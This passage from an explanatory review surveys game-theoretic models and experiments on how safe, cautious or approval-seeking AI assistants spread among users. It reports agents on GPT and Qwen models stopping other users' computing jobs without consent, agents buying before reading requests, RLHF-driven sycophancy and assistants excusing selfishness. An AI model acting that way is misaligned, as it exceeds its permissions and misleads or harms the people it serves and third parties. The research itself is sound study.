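| Public goods, 4 | 13 / 24 | 17 / 27 | 9 / 9 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods, 64 | 1 / 8 | 2 / 16 | 8 / 65 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 6 / 31 | 4 / 13 | 9 / 38 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 7 / 80 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool, 4 | 7 / 1 | 43 / 41 | 6 / 2 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool, 64 | 9 / 38 | 5 / 14 | 6 / 29 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users dominated all three games and welfare collapsed. The 23% in the collective risk game is no better a result than the other two figures, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24% on this scale. In groups of four, welfare was much higher, but selection favoured the collective attitude only in the common pool game, and only slightly, since random changes alone would keep the collective share at 50% on average.

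Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection protects cooperation in small groups. If half the population is collective, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of collective users. These groups can raise collective users' average earnings, even though collective users in mixed groups earn less than their selfish partners. For groups of 64, the chance that every member is collective is less than one in ten billion billion.

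This is probably only part of the explanation. In the public goods game, players who never contribute would still earn 1 − 2/n more on average than those who always do, which is 0.5 in groups of four. If lucky groupings were the main cause, spreading each user's payoff over more games should weaken their effect, but Willis and colleagues found hardly any change when they raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16. The strategies' responses to one another may matter more. Many contribute only if enough others did in the previous round. One contributor makes up a third of each other player's co-players in a group of four, but less than 2% in a group of 64. A third was often sufficient for the collective strategies from Claude and GPT to contribute.

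The attitude a user asks for also predicts the assistant's behavior only imperfectly. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated enough to keep welfare high even when everyone used them, while groups of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, Gemini's selfish strategies made up 87% of the population in the common pool game with groups of four, and welfare rose to 94%. In the same game with groups of 64, welfare reached only 50% when everyone used Gemini's collective strategies. How a developer designs a model to interpret such instructions can therefore matter as much as what the user intends.

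The simulated users have no switching costs or brand loyalty, and they know how well others are doing. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk rather than forecasts. The group-size effect had the same direction at all three values of β they tried.

### Competition between groups

Group selection can be stronger when people mostly copy members of their own group. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to two ways of using AI in creative work. Some people use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result.

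In the model, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in the group. Most learners fall short, but a few surpass their teacher, and the best of them becomes the teacher of the next generation. Both uses of AI reduce the average learner's error and make results more alike. Substitution has the larger effect on both, so the average learner gets closer to the teacher but fewer learners far surpass them.

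These effects conflict in an example with 1,000 learners, where the typical learning error without AI is 10 points and the spread of results is 2. In one of their comparisons, Zhong and colleagues assume that complementary use cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitution cuts both by half. The average learner then ends up 6.9 points below the teacher with complementary use and 4.4 points below with substitution. But the best learner surpasses the teacher by 6.2 points if everyone uses AI as a complement, and by only 2.5 if everyone uses it as a substitute.

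In a mixed population, everyone learns from the same teacher, so all users benefit equally from varied results. Like the shared harm, this benefit doesn't change how users compare with one another. Substitution leads by 2.5 points in every generation, so it spreads even though it slows later progress. Using the replicator equation, Zhong and colleagues find that substitution displaces both complementary use and working without AI.

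They then divide the population into groups. The boundaries give a group that uses AI as a complement time to pull ahead before substitution spreads in from outside. People in other groups then copy its members. In one simulated population of 1,000 people in three groups, complementary use took over when people looked within their own group 85% of the time. In a broader set of simulations with different parameters, they had to do so more than about 90% of the time. That is a demanding condition, since people often hear about AI tools from strangers online. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical validation and that AI might speed up learning enough to offset the loss of variety.

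Competition between groups helps safe designs spread only if each group suffers the harm it causes. Suppose one firm uses only safe assistants from the running example and another firm of equal size uses only unsafe ones. If the harm stays inside the firm, the safe firm's users get 4 each and the unsafe firm's users get 2, so other firms have reason to copy the safe one. If the harm spreads evenly over both firms, the safe firm's users get 2.5 and the unsafe firm's users get 3.5. Competition between firms then also favours the unsafe design.

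Other models also predict that people will rely on AI more than is good for them collectively. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people use AI. Under the replicator equation, everyone may end up using AI, but this is best for society only if the value of AI-assisted work does not fall with use. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes the ability to check AI output as a public good that weakens as people stop practising the skills it requires. Each person also has a reason to keep using AI heavily to avoid falling behind others, although everyone would prefer less use overall.

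### Agents that share a resource

Agents can also harm other people's interests through poor coordination, even if nobody has asked them to be selfish. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator that served all the users. The study tested up to five models in 77 scenarios involving a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

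The coordinator generally did better than the teams. With the computing budget, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value using Claude Opus 5, while teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30%. Using Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. In group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Some agents acted at others' expense. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. But many failures came from inaction or bad timing. As computing teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In group orders, some agents completed the purchase before reading messages about what others wanted.

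The experiments by Paliskara and colleagues show why users may not solve the problem by each choosing a better agent for themselves. A coordinator works only if the whole group hands its requests over to it, much as Schelling's agreement needs enough members to be worthwhile. The experiments do not show which kind of agent would spread, because users could not copy successful ones.

Changes to the shared system can avoid this difficulty because they apply to every agent. When the ordering platform blocked checkout until the purchasing agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of previously failed runs with Opus 5, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the block. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

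## A model of approval-seeking and harm-reducing assistants in one community

When everyone shares the harm from unsafe assistants, better information changes what users choose only if they care about other people. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) models a community whose members do care, to examine whether an assistant that tries to reduce harm can displace one that tries to please, and whether the community is then better off.

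Lewis-Sandy presents the model as a story about a village with two genies, which stand for AI assistants. The villagers' wishes stand for requests. Westly, the approval-seeking assistant, represents a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback and does whatever will satisfy the person asking. Eastly, the cautious assistant, can ask the villager a question or propose a modified wish before granting or refusing the request. At each step, it takes the option with the lowest harm score. An internal audit calculates this score as a weighted sum of four kinds of harm, which Lewis-Sandy calls greed, ego, aggression and deceit, and can count later harm for less.

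The results depend on four main assumptions about the community.

- Users can recognise in hindsight what their assistant did.
- They tell one another, and enough of this talk circulates for each user to respond to the community as a whole.
- Harm from the approval-seeking assistant goes into a shared record, the ledger, which only grows.
- Every request, to either assistant, uses up part of a shared pool of resources, which only shrinks.

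Users can switch assistants without penalty, but they do so slowly. From time to time, a user compares experiences with someone who has the other assistant and copies that person's choice with the probability given by the Fermi rule. Users learn much faster than they switch, so by the time they compare, they have already learned all they can from the community's current mix of assistants.

### What users compare

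Lewis-Sandy calculates the difference in perceived payoff between the two assistants from four quantities. Each is in units of the approval-seeking assistant's overstatement (how much better it initially seems than it is), so the overstatement equals 1. The last column gives values for an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| u | Private usefulness of the cautious assistant minus that of its rival | −0.1 |
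| d | Value that users place, on average, on the harm to others that the cautious assistant prevents | 1 |
| b | Amount by which uninformed users undervalue the cautious assistant | 0.3 |
| a | Amount of the overstatement that informed users see through | 0.8 |

In the basic set-up, u is zero or negative because the cautious assistant never gives users more than they asked for and sometimes gives them less. The undervaluation b arises because users feel a refusal at once but learn only later what it prevented.

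Each user also has an awareness threshold, which is the share of the community that must use the cautious assistant before this user has heard enough to judge. Below the threshold, the user undervalues the cautious assistant by b and believes the whole overstatement. Above it, if users forget nothing, the undervaluation disappears and the overstatement shrinks from 1 to 1 − a. Averaged over the community, the cautious assistant's perceived lead is

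u + d − 1 − b + (a + b) × (share of users who are informed)

In the example, the lead is −0.4 when nobody is informed and 0.7 when everybody is. Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that when a share X of the community uses the cautious assistant, a share X is informed. The lead is then −0.4 + 1.1X. It reaches zero at X = 0.4/1.1, so the tipping share is about 0.36.

This tipping share arises because the cautious assistant's users spread the information that others use to judge it. This is the only way the assistant gains from having more users, since it is equally good at every market share. The earlier tipping shares arose because an assistant became more useful as more people had it.

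### When the cautious assistant is favoured

Either assistant can remain dominant in this market, so Lewis-Sandy asks which is more likely to displace the other. The cautious assistant is favoured if a single person adopting it, in a community that otherwise uses the approval-seeking one, is more likely to start a takeover than a single adopter in the reverse situation.

Lewis-Sandy proves that three conditions are sufficient for the cautious assistant to be favoured in a large enough community. First, its lead must never fall as its share grows. Second, the lead must be negative when nobody uses the cautious assistant and positive when everybody does. Third, the average of the leads at any share and its mirror image, such as 20% and 80%, must never be negative and must be positive for at least one pair. In the example every such average is 0.15, so the cautious assistant is favoured. The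 general proof covers communities with more than 1/(0.5 − 0.36) members, or about 7. That minimum allows for less regular cases. In this example, adding up the leads shows that the cautious assistant is favoured in a community of any size.

The result changes if uninformed users undervalue the cautious assistant more. With a and b both at 0.8, the lead is −0.9 + 1.6X and the tipping share is about 0.56. The mirror-image averages are then −0.1, so the approval-seeking assistant is favoured. When thresholds are evenly spread, the cautious assistant is favoured only if

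a − b > 2(1 − d − u)

With d = 1 and u = −0.1, the right-hand side is 0.2. The amount of flattery that users see through must therefore exceed the amount of caution they initially miss by at least 0.2, which is twice the private usefulness they give up.

Lewis-Sandy finds much the same pattern with four other distributions of thresholds, in which some users need far more evidence than the rest. If the cautious assistant is slightly more useful to its own user (u = 0.1), it is favoured in most of the communities examined. If it is slightly less useful (u = −0.1), the favourable range is smaller and nearly disappears when a and b are equal. Under one of these distributions, 18% of users stay unconvinced even when everyone around them has switched. The tipping share in the invented example would rise from 0.36 to 0.44 if the same percentage of users could not be convinced and the other thresholds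 were evenly spread.

### Why the community must be small

A favoured assistant can still be very unlikely to take over, as the table shows for the original example with selection intensity β = 1.

| Users who compare notes | One cautious adopter takes over | One approval-seeking adopter takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 620 |
| 100 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 79 billion |

If users copied at random, the cautious assistant's chance of taking over would be 1 in 20 in the smaller community and 1 in 100 in the larger one. Its actual chance is lower in both, because its first adopters must win over neighbours who still see it as the inferior product. Lewis-Sandy uses the term "barrier" for the total disadvantage the assistant must overcome to reach the tipping share. On a graph of the lead against X, the barrier is the area of a triangle 0.36 wide and 0.4 high, which is about 0.073. The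 chance of a takeover shrinks roughly as exp(−0.073βN), where N is the number of users who compare experiences.

Lewis-Sandy calls N the community's effective size. It counts only the people who take part in the comparisons, so it can be much smaller than the number of customers.

A takeover can still happen if users try the cautious assistant often enough, but the shrinking pool sets a deadline. Lewis-Sandy's formula guarantees that the expected wait fits within the deadline if

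0.073βN + 1.1β + ln(N − 1) ≤ ln(number of trials before the pool runs out)

In the invented example, 0.073 is the barrier and 1.1 is the slope of the lead. At β = 1, a thousand trials are enough for a community of up to 32. A million trials are enough for up to 110, so a thousandfold increase in trials raises the limit less than fourfold. A larger community also empties the pool faster, leaving time for fewer trials.

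The ledger must also record enough harm for people to recognise the pattern before the pool is empty. Suppose that recognition takes 100 entries, and that each request to the approval-seeking assistant adds one entry and uses 2 units of the pool. The pool must then have more than 200 units to spare. The community's size does not affect this condition, because extra users speed up the recording of harm and the draining of the pool by the same factor. If some users already use the cautious assistant, the ledger fills more slowly and the pool needs more units to spare.

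A switching cost would make it harder for the cautious assistant to spread. Earlier, such a cost helped a better newcomer by making its first adopters reluctant to leave. Here the newcomer looks worse until it reaches the tipping share, and under the Fermi rule a large switching cost almost doubles the barrier.

### When the audit and the community disagree

The cautious assistant reduces harm as its own audit measures it. If the audit weights harms differently from the community, its score can improve while the community ends up worse off. In Lewis-Sandy's story, the villagers tell Eastly that they value honesty most. It watches closely for dishonest wishes and grants greedy ones. The greedy villager goes away satisfied, and the harm to the village appears only much later.

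Suppose an audit counts only deceit, but the community cares equally about deceit and greed. If the cautious assistant prevents 2 units of deceit and causes 3 units of greed, the audit shows an improvement of 2, while the community suffers a net loss of 1.

Lewis-Sandy treats each set of weights as an arrow and measures such disagreement as the angle between two arrows. Two sets in the same proportions have an angle of zero, and the two in this illustration are 45 degrees apart. As the angle grows, the harm prevented, as the community values it, can fall. In one worst case that Lewis-Sandy plots, d falls from 1 at zero degrees to zero at 45 degrees. The cautious assistant in the invented example is favoured only while d is above 0.85, so in that worst case it would stop being favoured at about 8 degrees.

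Such a failure at least leaves the badly audited assistant without a market. Lewis-Sandy calls it loud because the community keeps the approval-seeking assistant, whose harm eventually shows up in the ledger. The quiet failure occurs when the cautious assistant is so useful to its own users that it spreads even though it doesn't help the community or leaves it worse off. If the harm prevented has a net value of zero, this happens only when u exceeds about 0.8 in the four distributions Lewis-Sandy examines, and 0.75 in the invented example. The cautious assistant must therefore be much more useful than its rival, so the quiet failure resembles the familiar case of a popular product that harms third parties.

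That high threshold may be too reassuring. It depends on users responding to harm according to how they value it themselves, but most never see what happens to strangers. If they relied on the audit score instead, they would credit the cautious assistant with benefits to others that it did not provide, and could adopt it even at u = −0.1. This would be a serious risk in a real market because developers have good reason to advertise favourable audit results.

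Long deliberation can add to the damage. Each time the cautious assistant revises a request, it may reduce the harm its audit measures but increase a harm the audit omits. Suppose each revision removes 1 unit of measured harm and adds 1.5 units of unmeasured harm. After five revisions, the audit score has improved by 5, but total harm to the community has risen by 2.5. The user may agree at every step because they notice only the improvement. Lewis-Sandy finds that less demanding deliberation makes the cautious assistant easier to adopt but also allows longer chains of harmful revisions.

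Even an audit with the right weights can fail if harm appears late. If the cautious assistant takes over in one year and its worst effects appear after three, users choose before the evidence exists. By then nobody uses the rival, so nobody can report that life with it was better. In the model, the community can't go back. Even if someone tried the approval-seeking assistant again, the chance that a community of 100 would switch back is the 1 in 79 billion shown above.

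Once everyone has switched to the harm-reducing assistant, the ledger gets no new entries, whatever that assistant does. This is partly because Lewis-Sandy defines the ledger to record only harm from the approval-seeking assistant. A community that recorded complaints about both assistants would still learn that something was wrong, but it would need an alternative to switch to. Real developers keep releasing new designs, while the model has only two. Lewis-Sandy concludes that a harm-reducing assistant needs further controls from outside the model, because it benefits a community under narrower conditions than those under which it spreads.

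### Hindsight, flattery and talk

Lewis-Sandy checked the core of the mathematics with Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs. The core results therefore follow from the model's assumptions, but the check does not show whether real users and communities fit those assumptions.

There is good evidence for hindsight where outcomes are easy to see. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 200 people to shop with one of two assistants. One had been trained on a language model's imitation of the ratings people give right after a conversation. The other had been trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account. After shopping, participants rated their assistant out of 5, found out whether their purchase met their requirements, and then rated the assistant again.

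| Assistant learned from | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two assistants looked equally good to participants at first, although one often led people to buy the wrong thing. This is close to the overstatement in Lewis-Sandy's model, and it disappeared once people knew the outcome. However, the researchers told buyers the outcome directly, and that outcome concerned only the buyers. Participants who didn't buy anything got no new information. The experiment therefore doesn't show that users would discover harm to strangers, which the ledger has to reveal.

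Evidence from outside shopping also supports the assumption that approval-seeking assistants flatter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) lists studies in which language models agreed too readily with users on subjects from politics to theorem proving. Some earlier research found that training on human preferences can strengthen this tendency, though it was often unclear which part of the training was responsible.

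The assumption about talk between users is weaker, because social information did little to change people's beliefs about AI in the experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues. If the same is true of beliefs about rival assistants, few users will recognise the overstatement because of what others tell them, and *a* will be small. In the invented example, the cautious assistant stops being favoured when *a* falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

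Lewis-Sandy also simplifies by treating all users of the cautious assistant as equal sources of information, whether they adopted it yesterday or have watched its effects for a year. Lewis-Sandy acknowledges that if newcomers' evidence is weaker, the spread may be delayed or fail to start.

### How much caution puts users off

The model's b can't be taken directly from data, but researchers have measured how users react to refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used a natural experiment in chat logs. Language models respond partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and dataset with enough data, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites a study by Pasch of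 about 50,000 votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, compared with a usual rate of 36%.

These figures combine two things that the model separates. Some users leave because the refusal denied them something they needed, which belongs in u. Others leave because they don't appreciate what the refusal prevented, which belongs in b. Only the second loss shrinks as users become better informed. Not sending another message is also a much smaller step than switching to another assistant.

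A developer can reduce the reaction without waiting for the community to learn. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explaining occasional refusals raised users' satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Those users' average satisfaction with all the assistant's answers was 3.21, still slightly below the 3.38 of users who met no refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways of declining a request and found that flat refusals caused the worst reactions and partial compliance the mildest. This favours Eastly's option of proposing a modified wish.

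In the invented example, reducing b from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the tipping share from 0.36 to 0.22 and the barrier from 0.073 to 0.022. One cautious adopter among 100 users then has about a 1 in 220 chance of starting a takeover, up from 1 in 28,000. Better manners could therefore make a cautious assistant much more likely to spread, even if it prevented no more harm than before.

### Who compares notes with whom

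Lewis-Sandy assumes every user responds to the average of the whole community. Real users mostly hear from colleagues and friends, which could remove the limit on community size. Suppose the 100 users in the example work in ten offices of ten and hear only from colleagues. Four adopters are then enough to tip an office, and a single adopter has about a 1 in 11 chance of converting the whole office.

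Research on coordination games, in which people do better by choosing what others choose, supports this reasoning. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) found that when members of a large population meet at random, history largely determines which choice they settle on. When people deal with only a few neighbours, the risk-dominant choice can spread quickly. *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (Montanari and Saberi, 2008) extended this to many kinds of network. The risk-dominant choice spreads fast where most links are local. Having many links that reach across the whole network slows the spread, because a small group of adopters then has too many outside contacts who pull its members back. By this logic, a cautious assistant would spread more easily through close-knit teams than through online reviews that everyone reads.

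The size limit also depends on how precisely users compare assistants. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, studied a population in which everyone responds to everyone else. When people rarely make mistakes, the time it takes for most of them to adopt the better choice grows exponentially with population size. Above a critical rate of mistakes, that time stays bounded, however large the population. With an initial error rate of about 5%, it is roughly 20 to 50 rounds.

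People in that model choose for themselves instead of copying someone, so the new option can appear in many places at once. Noise helps less when people copy each other. In the example with 100 users, adding noise by lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises one cautious adopter's chance of a takeover from 1 in 28,000 to about 1 in 130, which is still below the 1 in 100 chance under random copying. AI users both copy others and try products they have seen advertised, so the strict size limit probably makes the cautious assistant's prospects look worse than they are.

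Lewis-Sandy ties β to the speed of learning, so that users who update their opinions in smaller steps also compare more precisely. This makes the barrier harder to cross in communities of slow learners. Lewis-Sandy does not derive this link, and a slow learner could just as well compare carelessly.

### The shrinking pool

The pool only sets a deadline. Its level doesn't affect either assistant's payoff, and requests to both assistants use it up equally fast, which is odd in a model where one assistant is meant to prevent harm. If the cautious assistant used half as much of the pool per request, consumption would be 18% lower at the tipping share, and the community would have more time. But the effect would be smallest at the beginning, when the cautious assistant has few users and extra time would help it most.

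Many shared resources also recover. Fish stocks regrow if people leave enough of them, and public trust can return after a scandal. If the pool refilled, a large community could wait as long as it needed for a takeover, although the harm would continue in the meantime. A community may also depend on several resources with different deadlines, and the most fragile one might run out before anyone noticed a problem with the others. A single pool that doesn't refill describes irreversible harm reasonably well, but it makes the deadline look more definite than it usually is.

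### Concern for others

The strongest assumption is that concern for others guides people's choices. In the invented example, d is 1, so users value the harm they spare others as much as the rival product's entire overstatement. The table shows how the outcome depends on d.

| d | Tipping share | Favoured assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | Cautious |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | Approval-seeking |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | Approval-seeking |
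| 0.3 or less | None below 1 | Approval-seeking |

People's approval of a product is a poor guide to whether they will choose it for themselves. In six online studies, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*) asked participants about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred cars that protected the passenger at all costs for themselves. A survey about cautious assistants could likewise show wide approval of a product that few respondents would choose.

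The model also uses only the average level of concern. Suppose half the users have d = 2 and the other half d = 0. The average is still 1, so Lewis-Sandy's equation predicts that one assistant will take over. But at every market share, the concerned half would prefer the cautious assistant and the other half its rival. If users compared the assistants carefully and judged by their own values, the market would settle at an even split.

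Using the assistants may also change how concerned people are. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play repeated games in small groups whose members had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. AI assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that offered excuses for selfishness lowered contributions by more than the others had raised them, and the effect lasted much longer. An approval-seeking assistant that tells users what they want to hear might routinely offer such excuses. If it lowered average concern in the invented example from 1 to 0.8, it would become the favoured assistant without becoming more useful.

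## Safety limits as a commitment that attracts users

In the models so far, a safety limit lowers its user's payoff, and its only benefit is less harm. But a limit can also benefit the user directly, because people treat the user differently when they can see that the user's AI can't cheat. A supplier might ship goods without a deposit to a buyer whose purchasing agent can't withhold payment, and save the cost of monitoring the deal. Economists call this commitment. Penalty clauses and escrow work the same way.

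Hendrycks claims that constrained agents lose out because unconstrained ones have more options. But those options are worth less if they make everyone else wary. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a constrained AI that attracts users for this reason, but its success gradually reduces the number of people who want it.

### The choice between two AIs

People meet in random pairs, and their AI agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them once. With Ao and Wu's illustrative values, each person's material payoff is as follows.

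| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect if they can. The others are conditional cooperators, who get a personal bonus of b = 3 from mutual cooperation. This bonus makes mutual cooperation worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by cheating a cooperator. Against a defector, they would rather defect too. Nobody can see which type anyone else is.

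Let x be the share of conditional cooperators. Without AI, a conditional cooperator who expects the others of that type to cooperate gets 6x from cooperating and 5x + (1 − x) from defecting, so cooperation is possible only if x is at least 1/2. If x is 1/3, everyone defects and gets 1.

Now each person chooses between a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. Both are free, and each player sees which AI the other chose before playing. Selfish people never choose the moral AI. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI cooperates with a moral AI because it is certain to cooperate. When x is below 1/2, they defect against another unconstrained AI because its owner is probably selfish.

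Suppose nobody has the moral AI yet. A conditional cooperator who adopts it gains 6 − 1 = 5 in every meeting with another conditional cooperator, and loses 1 − 0 = 1 in every meeting with a selfish person. Adoption is worthwhile if 5x > 1 − x, so x must be above 1/6. In general, the two thresholds are

adoption of the moral AI: (P − S) / (R + b − S)

cooperation without AI: (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S)

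When x is between 1/6 and 1/2, the moral AI produces cooperation that could not exist without it. Only some conditional cooperators adopt it, because existing adopters already cooperate with everybody and a new adopter gains nothing extra from meeting them. Adoption stops rising when the remaining gains equal the losses to selfish people. At x = 1/3, this happens when 60% of conditional cooperators have the moral AI.

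### Why demand dies out

At that point, 20% of the whole population uses the moral AI. A selfish person gets 5 from each of those users and 1 from everyone else, or 1.8 on average. A conditional cooperator with the moral AI gets 3 from a third of meetings and nothing from the rest, or 1 on average. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI gets 3 from each moral AI user and 1 from everyone else, or 1.4 on average. The average for all conditional cooperators is 1.16. The table gives the same calculation for other values of x.

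| Conditional cooperators | Share of population using moral AI | Their material payoff | Their payoff with bonus | Selfish people's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| 33% | 20% | 1.16 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 10% | 1.02 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 17% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ao and Wu assume that preferences spread if they bring higher material payoffs. Selfish people earn more whenever conditional cooperators make up over 1/6 of the population, so conditional cooperators become rarer and fewer people want the moral AI. Under the replicator equation, demand for it starts at 20% of the population and halves roughly every 0.8 time units. They prove that demand dies out under any rule that increases the higher-earning type's share. Conditional cooperators fall to 1/6, and everyone defects again.

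This result depends on counting only material payoffs. With the bonus included, conditional cooperators do better than selfish people in every row of the table except the last, where the two do equally well. If people imitated those who seemed most satisfied with their dealings instead of those who earned most, cooperative preferences would spread. The material measure is more plausible for firms, because a firm that keeps losing money closes no matter how much its owners value fair dealing.

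Ao and Wu assume that people's preferences change much more slowly than their choice of AI. If a society takes decades to become more selfish, the moral AI could sustain cooperation for many generations of products before demand for it ran out.

The moral AI also doesn't make people poorer. Without it, everyone in a population that starts at one third would have earned 1 throughout. With it, average earnings rise above 1 for a while and then return to 1. But the population loses half of its conditional cooperators, who might have made some later institution work.

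### Hidden limits, leaky limits and refusal

Ao and Wu then relax the assumption that everyone can see which AI the other side uses. If each person sees it only half the time, a moral AI gets a conditional cooperator to cooperate in only half of their meetings. The adoption threshold doubles to 1/3, so the moral AI makes cooperation possible in fewer populations, but selection against conditional cooperators also stops earlier. Greater transparency therefore makes cooperation possible in more populations but then reduces the share of conditional cooperators further. Ao and Wu show this for populations where people see the other's AI often enough, or more than a third of the time in the example.

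An occasional failure has the opposite effect. Suppose the limit fails one time in five, leaving the user free to choose. Others still see a moral AI and mostly expect cooperation, while the user sometimes escapes being cheated and sometimes gets to cheat. This makes the moral AI more attractive and lowers the threshold from 1/6 to 1/7, so conditional cooperators decline further before demand ends. In this example, the analysis applies to failure rates below one third. It also assumes that a failure returns control to the user; an agent that acted at random when it failed would be less attractive to users.

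The largest change comes from letting people refuse to deal with someone after seeing that person's AI. A refusal leaves both sides with an outside payoff, say 0.5. Everyone might then adopt the moral AI and refuse anyone without it. Selfish people do this too because everyone would refuse to deal with them if they used an unconstrained AI, leaving them with 0.5 instead of 3. Selfish people and conditional cooperators both earn 3, so selection no longer works against the cooperators.

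Other equilibria remain, however. If people generally accept every partner, the original equilibrium still holds for x above 1/6. One in six unconstrained AIs then belongs to a conditional cooperator, so a moral AI's user expects 6 × 1/6 = 1 from accepting an unconstrained AI, compared with 0.5 from refusing. Accepting is sensible for each person, but it keeps selfish people ahead.

There is also an equilibrium in which all conditional cooperators use the moral AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people deal among themselves. In the example, it exists when x, the share of conditional cooperators, is between 1/12 and 1/6. When x is 10%, conditional cooperators earn 0.75 on average and selfish people earn 0.95, because conditional cooperators refuse most of the people they meet and get only 0.5 each time. Above 1/6, selfish people would do better by adopting the moral AI. Refusal therefore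 works only when enough people practise it. A marketplace could bring this about by admitting only agents with proven limits.

### Generous agents and selective agents

Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, also study AI agents that always cooperate, but as extra players in the population instead of products that people choose. They call these agents Samaritan and compare them with Discriminatory agents, which cooperate only with people who cooperate. People in the model can copy the behaviour of other people or of the AI agents, following the Fermi rule.

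Samaritan agents always cooperate, and people who meet them sometimes follow their example. But they reward defectors as well as cooperators. Discriminatory agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so a defector never sees one cooperate, but they make cooperation more rewarding.

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives equations for a very large population. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Samaritan agents then lead everyone to cooperate if their share of the population exceeds 1 − exp(−β), where β is the selection intensity. Discriminatory agents do so if their share exceeds one half, whatever the value of β. The table shows the percentage of people who cooperate in the long run.

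| Share of AI agents | β | With Samaritan agents | With Discriminatory agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 1 | 6% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 1 | 87% | 100% |
| 60% | 5 | 1% | 100% |

When people copy others almost regardless of payoffs, a few generous role models are enough to raise cooperation. When people respond sharply to payoffs, they notice that defectors earn more, and only selective agents help. Zimmaro and colleagues add that if people can tell AI agents from humans, cooperation is higher when people ignore the AI agents' payoffs. In the second row of the table, doing so would raise cooperation from 6% to about 12%.

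Samaritan agents can keep being exploited because their number is fixed and someone else bears their losses. In Ao and Wu's model, the people who choose the moral AI bear those losses. A public body that wanted the benefits of generous agents could pay for them itself, as it does for other public goods. Selective agents are more like the right of refusal, since both deny cheaters the gains from cooperation.

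Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, reach a similar conclusion for the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. With 100 people in each role, a single AI agent that rejected unfair offers was enough to make both groups fair at β = 0.1. At β = 100, it took about 58, while AI agents that made generous offers to everyone had no effect. Agents that made fair offers only to people who would reject unfair ones did better than both other types, though the model assumes they know in advance who those people are.

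### How people treat an AI that always cooperates

The moral AI attracts users only if conditional cooperators cooperate with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner, after exchanging messages. Participants knew whether they faced a person or an AI agent. They cooperated significantly less with agents that always cooperated than with other people. Agents designed to be fair, which put their own interest slightly first and sometimes broke promises, got about as much cooperation as humans did.

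Participants who had played against the always-cooperative agents were split over whether others would exploit the agents or cooperate in return, which resembles Ao and Wu's two types. But exploitation was more common than with human partners. If only half of the conditional cooperators in the example cooperated with a moral AI, the adoption threshold would rise from 1/6 to 1/3, as it would if people saw the limit only half the time.

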